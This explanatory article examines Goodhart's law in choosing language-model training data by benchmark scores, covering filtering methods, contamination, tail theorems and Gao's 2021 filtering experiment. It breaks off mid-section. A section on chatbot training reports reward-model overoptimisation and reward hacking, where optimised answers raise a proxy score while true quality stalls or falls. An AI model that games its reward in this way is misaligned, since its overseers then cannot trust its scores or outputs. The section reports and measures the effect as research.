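# Goodhart's law in the benchmark-driven selection of AI training data

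## Benchmarks as measures and as targets for choosing data

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its relation to a goal once people optimise the measure. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and people now apply it to examinations, hospital statistics and citation counts. For developers of large language models, the measure is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. The goal is broad capability, meaning good performance across the wide range of tasks people want a model for. Developers use benchmarks both to grade their models and to decide which text a model trains on. The second use makes Goodhart's law a practical worry.

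### Pretraining and the data pool

During pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model learns to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the network, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The prediction error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. Almost any task can take the form of a text to continue. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, give the example of an English sentence followed by "translated to French is".

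Developers measure training computation in FLOPs (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic). A standard estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up fixed training runs for comparing datasets. One of them trains a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens, which takes about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 3,700 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

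Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots collected since 2007. Developers start with a pool of archive text that has had little or no cleaning, and discard most of it. Li and colleagues kept 3.8 trillion of 240 trillion tokens, less than 2%. Penedo and colleagues removed adult sites, non-English pages and very repetitive text from 96 snapshots, which left 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot reduced the total to 20 trillion, and further filters reduced it to 15 trillion.

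Some of the discarded text is junk, such as menus, gibberish, keyword lists and duplicates, and training on it can make a model worse. But much of the text is discarded because a training run uses only a limited number of tokens. For the 6.9-billion-parameter run, Li and colleagues supply a pool of 7.85 trillion tokens, so more than 98% of the pool would go unused even if every page in it were excellent. Data selection is the choice of which text to keep, and the filtering rate, the share of the pool that is kept, measures how strict that choice is. A filter can also be too strict, because a large model needs a lot of data and developers usually go through their data only once or a few times.

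### One benchmark, two uses

MMLU, a widely used benchmark, tests world knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions. The evaluator gives the model a question, often after a few solved examples, and takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The score is the share of questions the model gets right. Guessing would earn about 25%, so when averaging over many tests, Li and colleagues rescale each accuracy a to (a − r)/(1 − r), where r is the accuracy expected from guessing. An accuracy of 64% on a four-option test becomes 0.52.

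A benchmark score for a finished model only measures the model, because the training data are already fixed. But developers can also use the benchmark to choose the next model's training data. Penedo and colleagues did this at each stage of building their dataset. They trained more than 70 small models of 1.71 billion parameters that differed only in their data, scored them on eight benchmarks, and used the scores to guide their choice. Small models are a fair guide to larger ones. When Li and colleagues compared ten methods of curating data, results at 412 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with results at 6.9 billion, and results at 2.8 billion correlated at 0.98.

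Loss is easier to measure than benchmark performance, but it cannot be used to compare datasets. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out that easy text yields a low loss regardless of its value as training data. For example, a dataset containing only cookie notices would have a very low loss.

Intuition has also been a poor guide to choosing training data. Li and colleagues found human judgements of quality to be of limited value in picking good training text. Penedo and colleagues expected that removing near-duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once would raise scores, but scores barely rose. So they took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the tenth of it that this procedure had kept, and another on the text it had discarded, after removing duplicates within that text. The model trained on the discarded text scored higher. They inspected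 the data and found more advertising and incoherent keyword lists in the text that had been kept. Benchmark scores exposed a mistake that a reasonable person would have made, which is the best argument for letting scores guide the choice of data.

Penedo and colleagues chose their eight benchmarks because small models' scores on them varied little between runs, rose during training, and were above chance. These are sensible criteria for a measure, but none of them concerns whether the benchmarks cover what people will ask of a model. The team acknowledges that an evaluation closer to actual use might be more reliable.

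### Three routes from benchmark to data

The least direct route is to try several filters, train a model on what each one lets through, and keep the filter whose model scores best. Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics on a good and a poor version of the same web snapshot, derived 16 candidate filters from the differences, and kept the three that most improved the average benchmark score. One drops any page on which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. Together the three filters removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the score by about 1%. The team had begun the search partly to match an older dataset, C4, which still scored higher on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning.

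An algorithm can also search for the mixture of sources, such as web text, code and books, that scores best. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* lists the method of Diao and colleagues (2025) as an example of this approach. The method uses an algorithm to divide web text into clusters, then tunes each cluster's share through separate experiments. Such a search optimizes the score directly, but it treats all documents within a group as interchangeable.

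The most direct way to choose training data for a benchmark is to rank documents by their similarity to its questions and keep the closest. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* introduces benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which compares web pages with the example questions that benchmarks supply for training and by default keeps the top 10% of the pool, counted in tokens. The more recent *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) keeps 30 billion of 150 billion tokens.

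Part of the case for BETR is that every selection method has a target, and that researchers who keep revising their filters until the scores improve are already optimising for benchmarks, so they may as well do it openly. This argument is right but incomplete, because methods differ a great deal in how much they let the score shape the data. Picking three filters out of sixteen means choosing among 560 combinations, whereas ranking a pool page by page means making a separate decision on each of billions of documents, which gives a quirk of the benchmark far more chances to affect which data is selected.

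### The law and its two wordings

In the early 1970s, central banks began using the money supply to guide policy. Each bank tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

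The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Strathern had examinations in mind. The more everyone expects students to reach a certain grade, the less anyone can learn from the grade about a particular student.

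Strathern's sentence is easier to remember, but Goodhart's fits data selection better. Goodhart describes a regularity between two quantities and claims only that it will *tend* to collapse. For language models, the regularity is that models with higher scores on a benchmark are usually better at other things as well. People who rely on it have mostly seen it hold among models whose developers did not choose training data for that benchmark. Experiments are needed to test whether it still holds when developers do.

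Goodhart's explanation depends on people's reactions. The public adjusts to the target, and officials who want to report success overlook this. A web page from 2013 does not react to a filter from 2024, so if the relation between score and capability weakens in data selection, selection itself must be able to weaken it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that merely keeping the options that score highest on an imperfect measure can destroy the measure's correlation with the goal, depending on how the measure's errors are distributed. Theorists since Goodhart have sorted such failures into four kinds, not all of which require anyone to game the target.

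### Targeting and contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. It makes a benchmark unreliable because a model may reproduce an answer it has memorised. Benchmark targeting means selecting training data to raise scores on specific benchmarks, without using their test questions.

Two checks make leaked test questions an unlikely explanation for the gains from targeting benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compares two versions of its method, BETR, one aimed at the benchmarks' training questions and one aimed at the test questions. The average scores were 62.3 and 62.4. If leaked test questions were driving the gains, the second version should have scored much higher. Keeping text that overlapped with the tests gave 62.5, and removing it gave 62.3. Li and colleagues similarly deleted passages that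 matched MMLU or HellaSwag questions from their own dataset and trained again. Accuracy rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag. Searches for matching text miss paraphrases, so neither check can exclude every form of leakage.

A model that gains from targeting a benchmark does answer new questions of the tested kind better, but its score becomes a weaker guide to its other abilities. Li and colleagues guided their data selection mainly by tests of language understanding. Models trained on the resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, are competitive on such tests but lag on code and mathematics. The MMLU result alone would not have revealed this weakness. The team attributes it to their focus on language understanding and suggests adding specialised data.

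Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" as a broad term for any use of knowledge about the kind of task in a test, including putting question-and-answer templates in the pretraining text. They say a developer may do this unintentionally by choosing data through repeated benchmark comparisons, and they cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as models whose data mixtures were chosen that way. They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but object that it makes scores hard to compare between models trained on the test task to different degrees.

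### Held-out tasks

Nobody can measure broad capability, so nobody can check whether a rising score still reflects it. There is no complete list of the things people want from a language model, let alone a test for each. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note more generally that a true goal may take too long to compute or be impossible to write down, which is why people use proxies (measurable quantities that stand in for the goal).

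Researchers therefore estimate broad capability with held-out tasks, which had no influence on the choice of data. The experiments on BETR use a set of ten common benchmarks and a separate set of 39 others, with overlaps removed, so that researchers can select data for one set and test on the other. *OPUS* (2026) presents a method that steers selection during training towards a benchmark-based proxy, and it includes a comparison on benchmarks outside the proxy for the same reason. OPUS outperformed the competing methods there too, which is evidence that it had not merely fitted its own targets.

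Held-out tasks can still make a data selection method look better than it is. Some closely resemble the target task. Selecting data for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, also raises scores on MMLU and other tests of knowledge, so gains on those tests are weak evidence of broad improvement. Held-out tasks also become targets once a developer uses their scores to adjust the filter.

Held-out benchmarks can influence the choice of training data indirectly. Li and colleagues adopted the cleaning rules of an earlier dataset, RefinedWeb, because it scored best of four datasets on their suite of 53 tasks. One of the two data pools in the BETR experiments was cleaned with those rules, and the 39 held-out benchmarks come from the same suite. Those tasks therefore had a small influence on what data was available to select, through a single choice among four datasets. This influence affects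 every method that draws on the pool.

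## How selecting harder on a proxy can stop helping

Two filters can rank the same pages by the same score, with one keeping the top 10% and the other the top 1%. The stricter filter relies more heavily on the score, and its dataset may be better than the other's, no better, or worse. The result depends on how the score differs from the goal and how often the score is badly wrong.

### Four kinds of failure

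*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a proxy can destroy its statistical relationship with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose a developer trains one small model on each of several datasets and keeps the dataset whose model scores highest. That dataset is probably good, but its score probably also benefited from luck, such as a favourable random starting point for the training run. Its true quality therefore tends to fall short of its score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this kind of failure as unavoidable because it affects every inexact measure.

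Extremal failure happens when selection moves into a range where the old relationship between proxy and quality no longer holds. The punctuation filter of Penedo and colleagues removes pages where fewer than 12% of lines end in punctuation, and such pages are quite likely to be menus or keyword lists. If a developer raised the cut-off to 95%, the filter would also remove computer code, tables and most poetry, and more punctuation would no longer indicate a better page. Manheim and Garrabrant trace extremal failure to two sources. Sometimes people have fitted too simple a rule to a limited range of cases, and sometimes the relationship itself changes past some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds beyond its design limit. A 2021 experiment in which filtering web text too hard produced worse models may be an example of extremal failure.

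In causal failure, a developer acts on something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Scores on multiple-choice tests correlate with other abilities partly because broad knowledge helps with both, so a developer who fills the training data with quizzes may teach the model the format but little knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same failure in a school. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, pupils do better on two different tests, but their scores on the two probably become less correlated. The pupils aren't necessarily worse off, though further coaching may be a poor use of time. Contamination is a more blatant case, comparable to a teacher changing the grades.

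Adversarial failure involves other people with goals of their own, who can tailor new pages, though not archived ones, to a filter. If advertisers want their text in training data and know that developers favour pages resembling textbooks, they can write advertisements that look like textbooks. A company that sells training data and earns more when benchmark scores rise has a similar incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures caused by such incentives cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

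Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four kinds of Goodhart failure tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. This order is a rough guide, and contamination is an exception because it can happen by accident, without any optimisation. Manheim and Garrabrant's distinction between selecting and intervening is more useful for data selection. Regressional and extremal failures can arise just from selecting among existing things, whereas causal failure requires someone to change something. A developer who filters documents does both, because selecting the documents changes the model trained on them.

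### The best of a hundred datasets

Regressional failure is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate datasets whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer trains one model on each and measures its score, which equals the dataset's true quality plus independent noise, also with a standard deviation of 1 point. Both are normally distributed (bell-shaped), so measured scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring dataset therefore scores, on average, about 3.5 points above the mean, but its true quality is only about 1.8 points above the mean.

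The true lead is half the apparent lead because quality and noise have equal variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula: the true lead is the apparent lead times Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)), where X is the true quality, Z is the noise and Var is the variance. Statisticians call this expected shortfall the optimizer's curse.

A real lead of 1.8 points is still worth having, since a random choice would gain nothing on average and a perfect measure would gain 2.5. Searching more widely increases the real lead. With 1,000 candidates, the winner looks 4.6 points better than average but is only 2.3 points better. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), the apparent gain from picking the best of N candidates grows roughly as √(2 ln N). If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, a share ρ² of that gain (here one half)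 is real and the rest is noise. With noise of this kind, harder selection never makes things worse, but the exaggeration grows along with the real gain.

The calculation also helps decide how to allocate a limited number of training runs. Averaging four runs for each of the 100 datasets halves the noise and raises the winner's true lead to about 2.2 points. Testing 400 different datasets with one run each gives a lead of about 2.1. A new run on the winning dataset after it has been chosen gives an estimate free of the optimizer's curse.

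Demski and Garrabrant discuss correcting for noise with a Bayes estimate, which pulls each score towards the typical value and pulls noisier scores further. This can change which dataset is chosen when some scores are noisier than others. In the example, a dataset with a 3-point lead after one run has an expected true lead of 1.5. One with a 2.2-point lead averaged over four runs has an expected true lead of about 1.8, so it is the better choice. But neither repeated runs nor this correction helps with errors that recur in every run, such as a benchmark's bias towards quiz-like text.

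### Measure, goal and discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang allow for errors that are not normal. They write

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. Someone keeps the fraction α of items with the highest M. In data selection α is the filtering rate. The correlation between M and G over the whole pool is ρ, and the question is what happens to the correlation within the kept group as α shrinks.

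In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation between proxy score and quality among the kept items falls to about zero, so selecting harder doesn't help. In the strong form, the correlation becomes negative, so higher-scoring items tend to be worse and selecting harder does harm.

For most of their theorems El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that ξ is independent of G, so the measure is as likely to overrate a bad item as a good one. The noise-to-signal ratio ε is the standard deviation of ξ divided by that of G, and it follows from the correlation:

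ε = √(1/ρ² − 1)

Two measures with the same ρ can behave very differently under strict selection, because ρ reflects the ordinary items and strict selection depends on the extremes. The difference comes from the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Normal errors have a light tail, so the probability of an upward error of more than five standard deviations is less than one in a million. Under a power law, which has a heavy tail, doubling the size of a large error always divides its probability by the same factor, so huge errors remain possible.

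A bad page needs a larger error than a good page to pass a high threshold, so bad pages pass less often. How far the passing pages land above the threshold, their overshoot, depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, the average overshoot shrinks as the error needed grows, so the good pages that pass score higher on average. With exponential errors, the average overshoot is the same for every page. With power-law errors, the average overshoot grows in proportion to the error needed, so the bad pages that pass score higher on average.

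For example, let G run from 0 to 1, set the threshold at 3, and let the probability density of an error of size x fall as x to the power −3.5. A good page with G = 0.9 needs an error of at least 2.1 to pass. If it passes, it exceeds the threshold by 1.4 on average, for an average score of 4.4. A bad page with G = 0.1 needs an error of at least 2.9, but if it passes, it exceeds the threshold by 1.9 on average and scores 4.9. Raising the threshold further therefore removes proportionally more good pages than bad ones. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculation for this kind of error, as the filter gets stricter, the average goal value first rises and then drops sharply, back to the average of the unfiltered pool.

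*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two more general results about raising the selection threshold when the proxy is the sum of the goal and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the average goal value eventually returns to its level before selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value rises without limit. Intuitively, when the sum of two quantities is extreme, it is usually because the heavy-tailed one alone is extreme.

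El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive two rules of thumb for how strict a filter can safely be. With heavy-tailed errors and a goal that has a maximum, trouble starts at around α ≈ ε. With a normal goal and normal errors, there is little to worry about as long as

α > exp(−1/(2ε²))

When the correlation between the measure and the goal is 0.9, ε is 0.48, and the smallest share of the pool a filter should keep is about 48% under the heavy-tailed rule and 12% under the normal rule. At a correlation of 0.99, these limits fall to 14% and about two items in a hundred billion, respectively. Safely keeping only the top 1% under the heavy-tailed rule would require a correlation of 0.99995.

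The theorem behind the 48% figure applies when ε is close to zero, and the true limit differs from ε by a factor that depends on the tail. The theorem also assumes that item quality has a maximum. If the goal has a power-law tail, as the error does, the problem starts only under much stricter selection. In one such calculation, ε is 1/256, but the strong form appears only when the filter keeps about one item in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation within the kept group approaches 1, so the measure works best among the top items.

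For a filter that keeps 10% of the pool, as BETR does by default, the heavy-tailed rule would require a correlation of 0.995. Any score for web pages is unlikely to be that accurate, yet filters this strict do improve models. Either the errors in document scores have lighter tails than the rule assumes, or choosing documents in bulk differs from choosing single items.

### A vanishing correlation and a falling goal

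A weak correlation between a proxy and its target among the top items is not a sign that selection has gone too far, though people often treat it as one. Height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players are best because they are all tall already, but a team that ignored height when recruiting would still do badly.

The table gives the figures for a normal goal and normal, independent errors, with a correlation of 0.9 over the whole pool.

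| Share of the pool kept | Correlation within the kept group | Average goal, in standard deviations above the pool's average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 1.58 |
| 1% | 0.54 | 2.40 |
| 0.1% | 0.47 | 3.03 |

As the filter gets stricter, the correlation keeps falling and the average goal keeps rising. Neither trend changes abruptly at 12%, the limit given by the normal rule, where the correlation is still about 0.66. In theory, the correlation approaches zero as the filter becomes infinitely strict, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that it does so extremely slowly.

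When a proxy's errors are exponentially distributed, stricter selection eventually stops raising the average goal. Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors average 0.1. Once the filter keeps less than about 10% of the pool, the proxy and the goal have exactly zero correlation within the kept group, and the average goal stays at 0.90 however strict the filter becomes. A developer who stopped there would have an excellent set of pages.

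In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use "benign" for cases where the correlation vanishes while the goal goes to its maximum. They also redefine the older terms by what happens to the average goal. The law is weak if the goal stays short of its maximum and strong if it falls to its minimum. A goal with a maximum and independent power-law errors gives a negative correlation, which is strong under the 2024 definition. The same case is weak under the 2025 definition because the goal only falls back to its average.

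The main purpose of the 2025 paper is to drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. That assumption is doubtful for training data. A score based on similarity to test questions might systematically overrate shallow quiz pages, for instance. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence changes the size of the gain but the outcome stays benign. At high thresholds, the average goal grows in proportion to the threshold, at the rate

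(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance, which is positive if the errors tend to favour good items. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, each extra point of threshold adds 0.8 points to the goal if there is no dependence. It adds 0.71 if c = 0.25 and a full point if c = −0.25. Errors that favour good items look harmless, but they stretch the scale, so each point on it is worth less.

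When errors are heavy-tailed, dependence between the error and the goal can make the outcome much worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which bad items tend to have the largest errors, and the average goal falls to its minimum as selection gets harder. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a lighter tail is not always safer when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already found a worse case, in which the average goal falls without limit. Their errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but the tail is heaviest for the worst items. The equivalent in data selection would be a filter that usually recognises junk but very occasionally gives a piece of junk an enormous score.

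Demski and Garrabrant describe a quantilizer, a procedure that keeps the top fraction f of a trusted pool and chooses at random from that fraction. If the average error over the whole pool is at most c, the procedure overrates its choices by at most c/f on average. This bound requires no assumption about tails or independence, because it allows for the worst case, in which all the error is in the part the procedure keeps. Sampling training text from the top of a filtered pool works in much the same way. If the goal is scored from 0 to 1 and the average error is 0.02, keeping 10% limits the average overrating to 0.2. Keeping 2% raises the limit to 1, and the bound then gives no protection because overrating can't exceed 1 anyway.

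### A fixed budget

A proxy can also mislead without any noise, because a training run can use only a limited amount of text. In this illustrative example, whose formulas are not estimates from real models, a share x of the text serves the benchmark and the rest serves other tasks. The model scores √x on the benchmark and √(1 − x) on the other tasks, with the square roots representing diminishing returns. Breadth is the average of the two scores.

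| Share x for the benchmark | Benchmark | Other tasks | Breadth | Breadth if half the benchmark text also helps other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Raising x from 0.1 to 0.5 increases both the benchmark score and breadth. Raising it further to 0.9 increases the benchmark score to 0.95 but brings breadth back down to 0.63. A developer who had tried only values below 0.5 would have seen the two rise together and might reasonably have concluded that the benchmark was a good guide. The trade-off is worst in the last steps, where going from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.05 to the benchmark score and lowers the score on the other tasks from 0.32 to 0.

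The last column assumes instead that half of the text chosen for the benchmark also helps with other tasks, so their score is √(1 − x/2). Breadth then rises all the way to x = 1. If only a fifth of the chosen text helps with other tasks, breadth peaks at x ≈ 0.69, but if about 38% or more does, breadth keeps rising to x = 1. Under a limited budget, whether targeting a benchmark is harmful therefore depends on how much the chosen text helps with other tasks, which only experiments can show. Searches for the best mixture of sources adjust shares like x directly, so they can reduce breadth even when their measurements are precise.

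### Overoptimised reward models

The best-known measurements of performance on a goal rising and then falling come from the later stages of chatbot training. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then tune the chatbot to earn a high predicted score. Gao and colleagues studied how far this tuning can go before the answers get worse. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model's preferences. They then optimised answers against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.

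The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. When they kept the best of n answers, it followed the curve

d(a − bd)

where a and b are fitted constants and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions). The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000. Proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. Normal, independent noise cannot explain the decline, because the gold score would then keep rising along with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal failure, since optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. A proxy might learn that longer answers are better,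 for example, and go on rewarding length past the point where it helps.

Later work supports the finding. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimisation in several kinds of training, including methods that use no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more data makes more optimisation worthwhile, but only slowly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an imperfect proxy can be useful to an optimiser with limited abilities but disastrous for a sufficiently capable one, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law.

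Selecting harder on a proxy sometimes stops improving the true goal without measurably harming it, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run on legal reasoning in which the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

When the goal does fall, heavy tails may not be the cause. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also think the errors are probably not independent of the goal in practice. Together with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, this suggests that dependence between the errors and the goal is the more likely cause, although the two teams studied different models.

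### Documents and the models trained on them

In the M = G + ξ model, each item has its own value of G, and whoever selects an item gets that value. In data selection, however, a developer selects documents, but the goal, broad capability, belongs to the model trained on them. A document has no fixed value of its own. A model may learn a good deal from the first clear explanation of photosynthesis and almost nothing from the ten-thousandth. A filter that scores pages one at a time could give all ten thousand the highest score and leave no room for other subjects, such as cookery or contract law.

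Choosing in bulk also changes which errors matter. A wildly wrong score ruins the choice of a single item, but a few thousand such scores among a billion selected pages will hardly affect the model. This may be why filters can keep 10% of a pool without the collapse that the heavy-tailed rule would predict. But errors that all lean the same way do not cancel out, so strict selection on a score that slightly favours one subject or style will fill the dataset with that subject or style. For documents, then, the budget example is probably a better guide than the theorems about tails.

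The theorems fit better when the items are whole datasets, as in the example of the best of a hundred, because each dataset leads to a model with some level of capability and the developer chooses just one. But developers compare only dozens or hundreds of datasets, so they rarely reach the extremes where tails dominate. Benchmark accuracy is also always between 0% and 100%, which limits how large an error can be.

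Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply the theorems to trained models and argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require knowing the tail of ξ, and therefore the true goal, which nobody can write down. This is a fair objection to using either rule of thumb to set a filter. Developers can still look for the breaking point by training models on the same pool at several filtering rates and comparing them on held-out tasks, though the best rate may differ for another pool or a larger model.

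## The 2021 experiment on filtering web text too hard

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Leo Gao (2021) trained models on web text filtered at six different strengths. The filter used each page's resemblance to a collection called OpenWebText2 as a proxy for quality. As the filter became stricter, the models' average accuracy rose and then fell, contrary to the common assumption at the time that discarding more web text would leave better text behind. Gao did not use benchmarks to choose the pages, so every benchmark in the experiment was a held-out task.

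### A classifier and a randomised threshold

Gao took the filtering method from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes training a small classifier to tell curated text, such as Wikipedia and books, from raw Common Crawl, then choosing pages by its scores. OpenAI released neither the data nor the models, so Gao used a fastText classifier, a simple program that judges a text by its words and short word sequences. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) had used the same type of classifier to build *The Pile*, a public training dataset drawn from 22 sources.

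Gao's classifier learned to separate OpenWebText2 from unfiltered Common Crawl, and it gives each page a score between 0 and 1. OpenWebText2 contains about 17 million pages whose Reddit links had a combined vote score of at least 3. The filter therefore uses similar wording as a proxy for Reddit votes, which are themselves a proxy for quality.

The cut-off is random. A page with score s stays in the dataset if

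τ > 1 − s

where τ is a random number from a Pareto distribution (a power law) with parameter α. In NumPy, the software library that Brown and colleagues used for this rule, such numbers start at 0 and exceed x with probability (1 + x)^(−α). The filter therefore keeps a page with probability (2 − s)^(−α). A page with a perfect score always stays, and a higher α makes the filter harsher on all the others. The table gives the share of pages that Gao's filter discarded at each setting, along with the chance of survival for three example scores.

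| α | Pages discarded | Chance of keeping a page with s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 64% | 25% | 44% | 83% |
| 3 | 76% | 13% | 30% | 75% |
| 4 | 83% | 6% | 20% | 68% |
| 5 | 88% | 3% | 13% | 62% |
| 8 | 93% | 0.4% | 4% | 47% |

Most web text does not look much like OpenWebText2. The average page must score between 0.18 and 0.30 for the filter to discard 41% of pages at α = 1.

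Brown and colleagues chose α = 9 so that the filter would keep mostly high-scoring pages but still admit some that were unlike the curated text. Gao estimated that they discarded about 98.7% of their data, more than Gao did at any setting. As evidence that the filter helped, they reported a lower loss on a range of sample texts, which is a narrower check than a set of benchmarks.

### Six training sets of equal size

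Gao built a 40 GB training set for each value of α in the table. Filling a set took roughly 70 GB of raw text at α = 1 and 580 GB at α = 8, assuming that kept and discarded pages are about equally long. The models trained on these sets all had 1.3 billion parameters and the same settings, and each trained for 25,000 steps of 256 sequences. If a sequence held 2,048 tokens, as in GPT-3, each model trained on about 13 billion tokens, or 1.4 passes through its data.

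A stricter filter normally leaves less text, so a model trained on its output might do worse simply for lack of data. Here every model was trained on the same amount of text, so a fall in scores had to come from what the text contained. The design even favours strict filters, because a developer with a fixed pool would also lose text by filtering more strictly.

### The rise and fall of accuracy

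The 13 tasks included commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension, science questions, mathematical word problems and questions about biomedical research. The models answered without seeing any solved examples. Average accuracy rose as the filter tightened, then declined. Gao did not train a model on unfiltered text, so the improvement is relative to a model trained on text from a filter that already discarded 41% of pages.

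Results on the individual tasks were less consistent. On several, the models scored close to chance or too erratically to show a trend, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, also showed little pattern. Scores on most of the remaining tasks rose and then fell, but at different points. The best setting for PiQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, differed from the best setting for LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage of fiction. Accuracy on PubmedQA, a biomedical test, dropped much more suddenly than on the others.

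On almost every task, some looser filter beat the strictest one. If stricter filtering were always better, the strictest filter should have won most of the time, so this result is strong evidence against that assumption. It is weak evidence that strict filtering hurt performance, because if all six filters were equally good, the strictest would come first by chance on only about two of the 13 tasks.

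The shape of the curves is better evidence of harm. Six scores in random order would rise steadily to a peak and then fall steadily only about 4% of the time. But Gao's error bars reflect only the limited number of test questions, not random variation between training runs. Gao also ran all 13 tests on the same models, so one poor training run could have lowered many scores at once. Repeating the runs from different random starting points would show how much of the decline is real.

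The turning points probably hold only for this classifier and these tasks, and Gao did not expect them to transfer. Li and colleagues later filtered even more strictly with a different classifier and got good models. Model size and training time also matter. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that, with enough computation, training on an unfiltered pool worked better than using any of the five filters they tried.

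### Missing books and missing medicine

Gao suspected that the filter was throwing out whole kinds of good writing because they did not resemble pages that are popular on Reddit. To test this, Gao trained a second classifier to tell OpenWebText from BookCorpus2, a collection of about 18,000 books by unpublished authors, and used it to measure how book-like each filtered training set was. As the filter tightened, book-like text should become more common if the filter favoured good writing in general, since junk looks nothing like a book, but rarer if it merely favoured text like OpenWebText2. Gao ran the same test with PubMed Abstracts, a collection of biomedical paper summaries. BookCorpus2 resembles the material in LAMBADA, and PubMed Abstracts resembles the material in PubmedQA.

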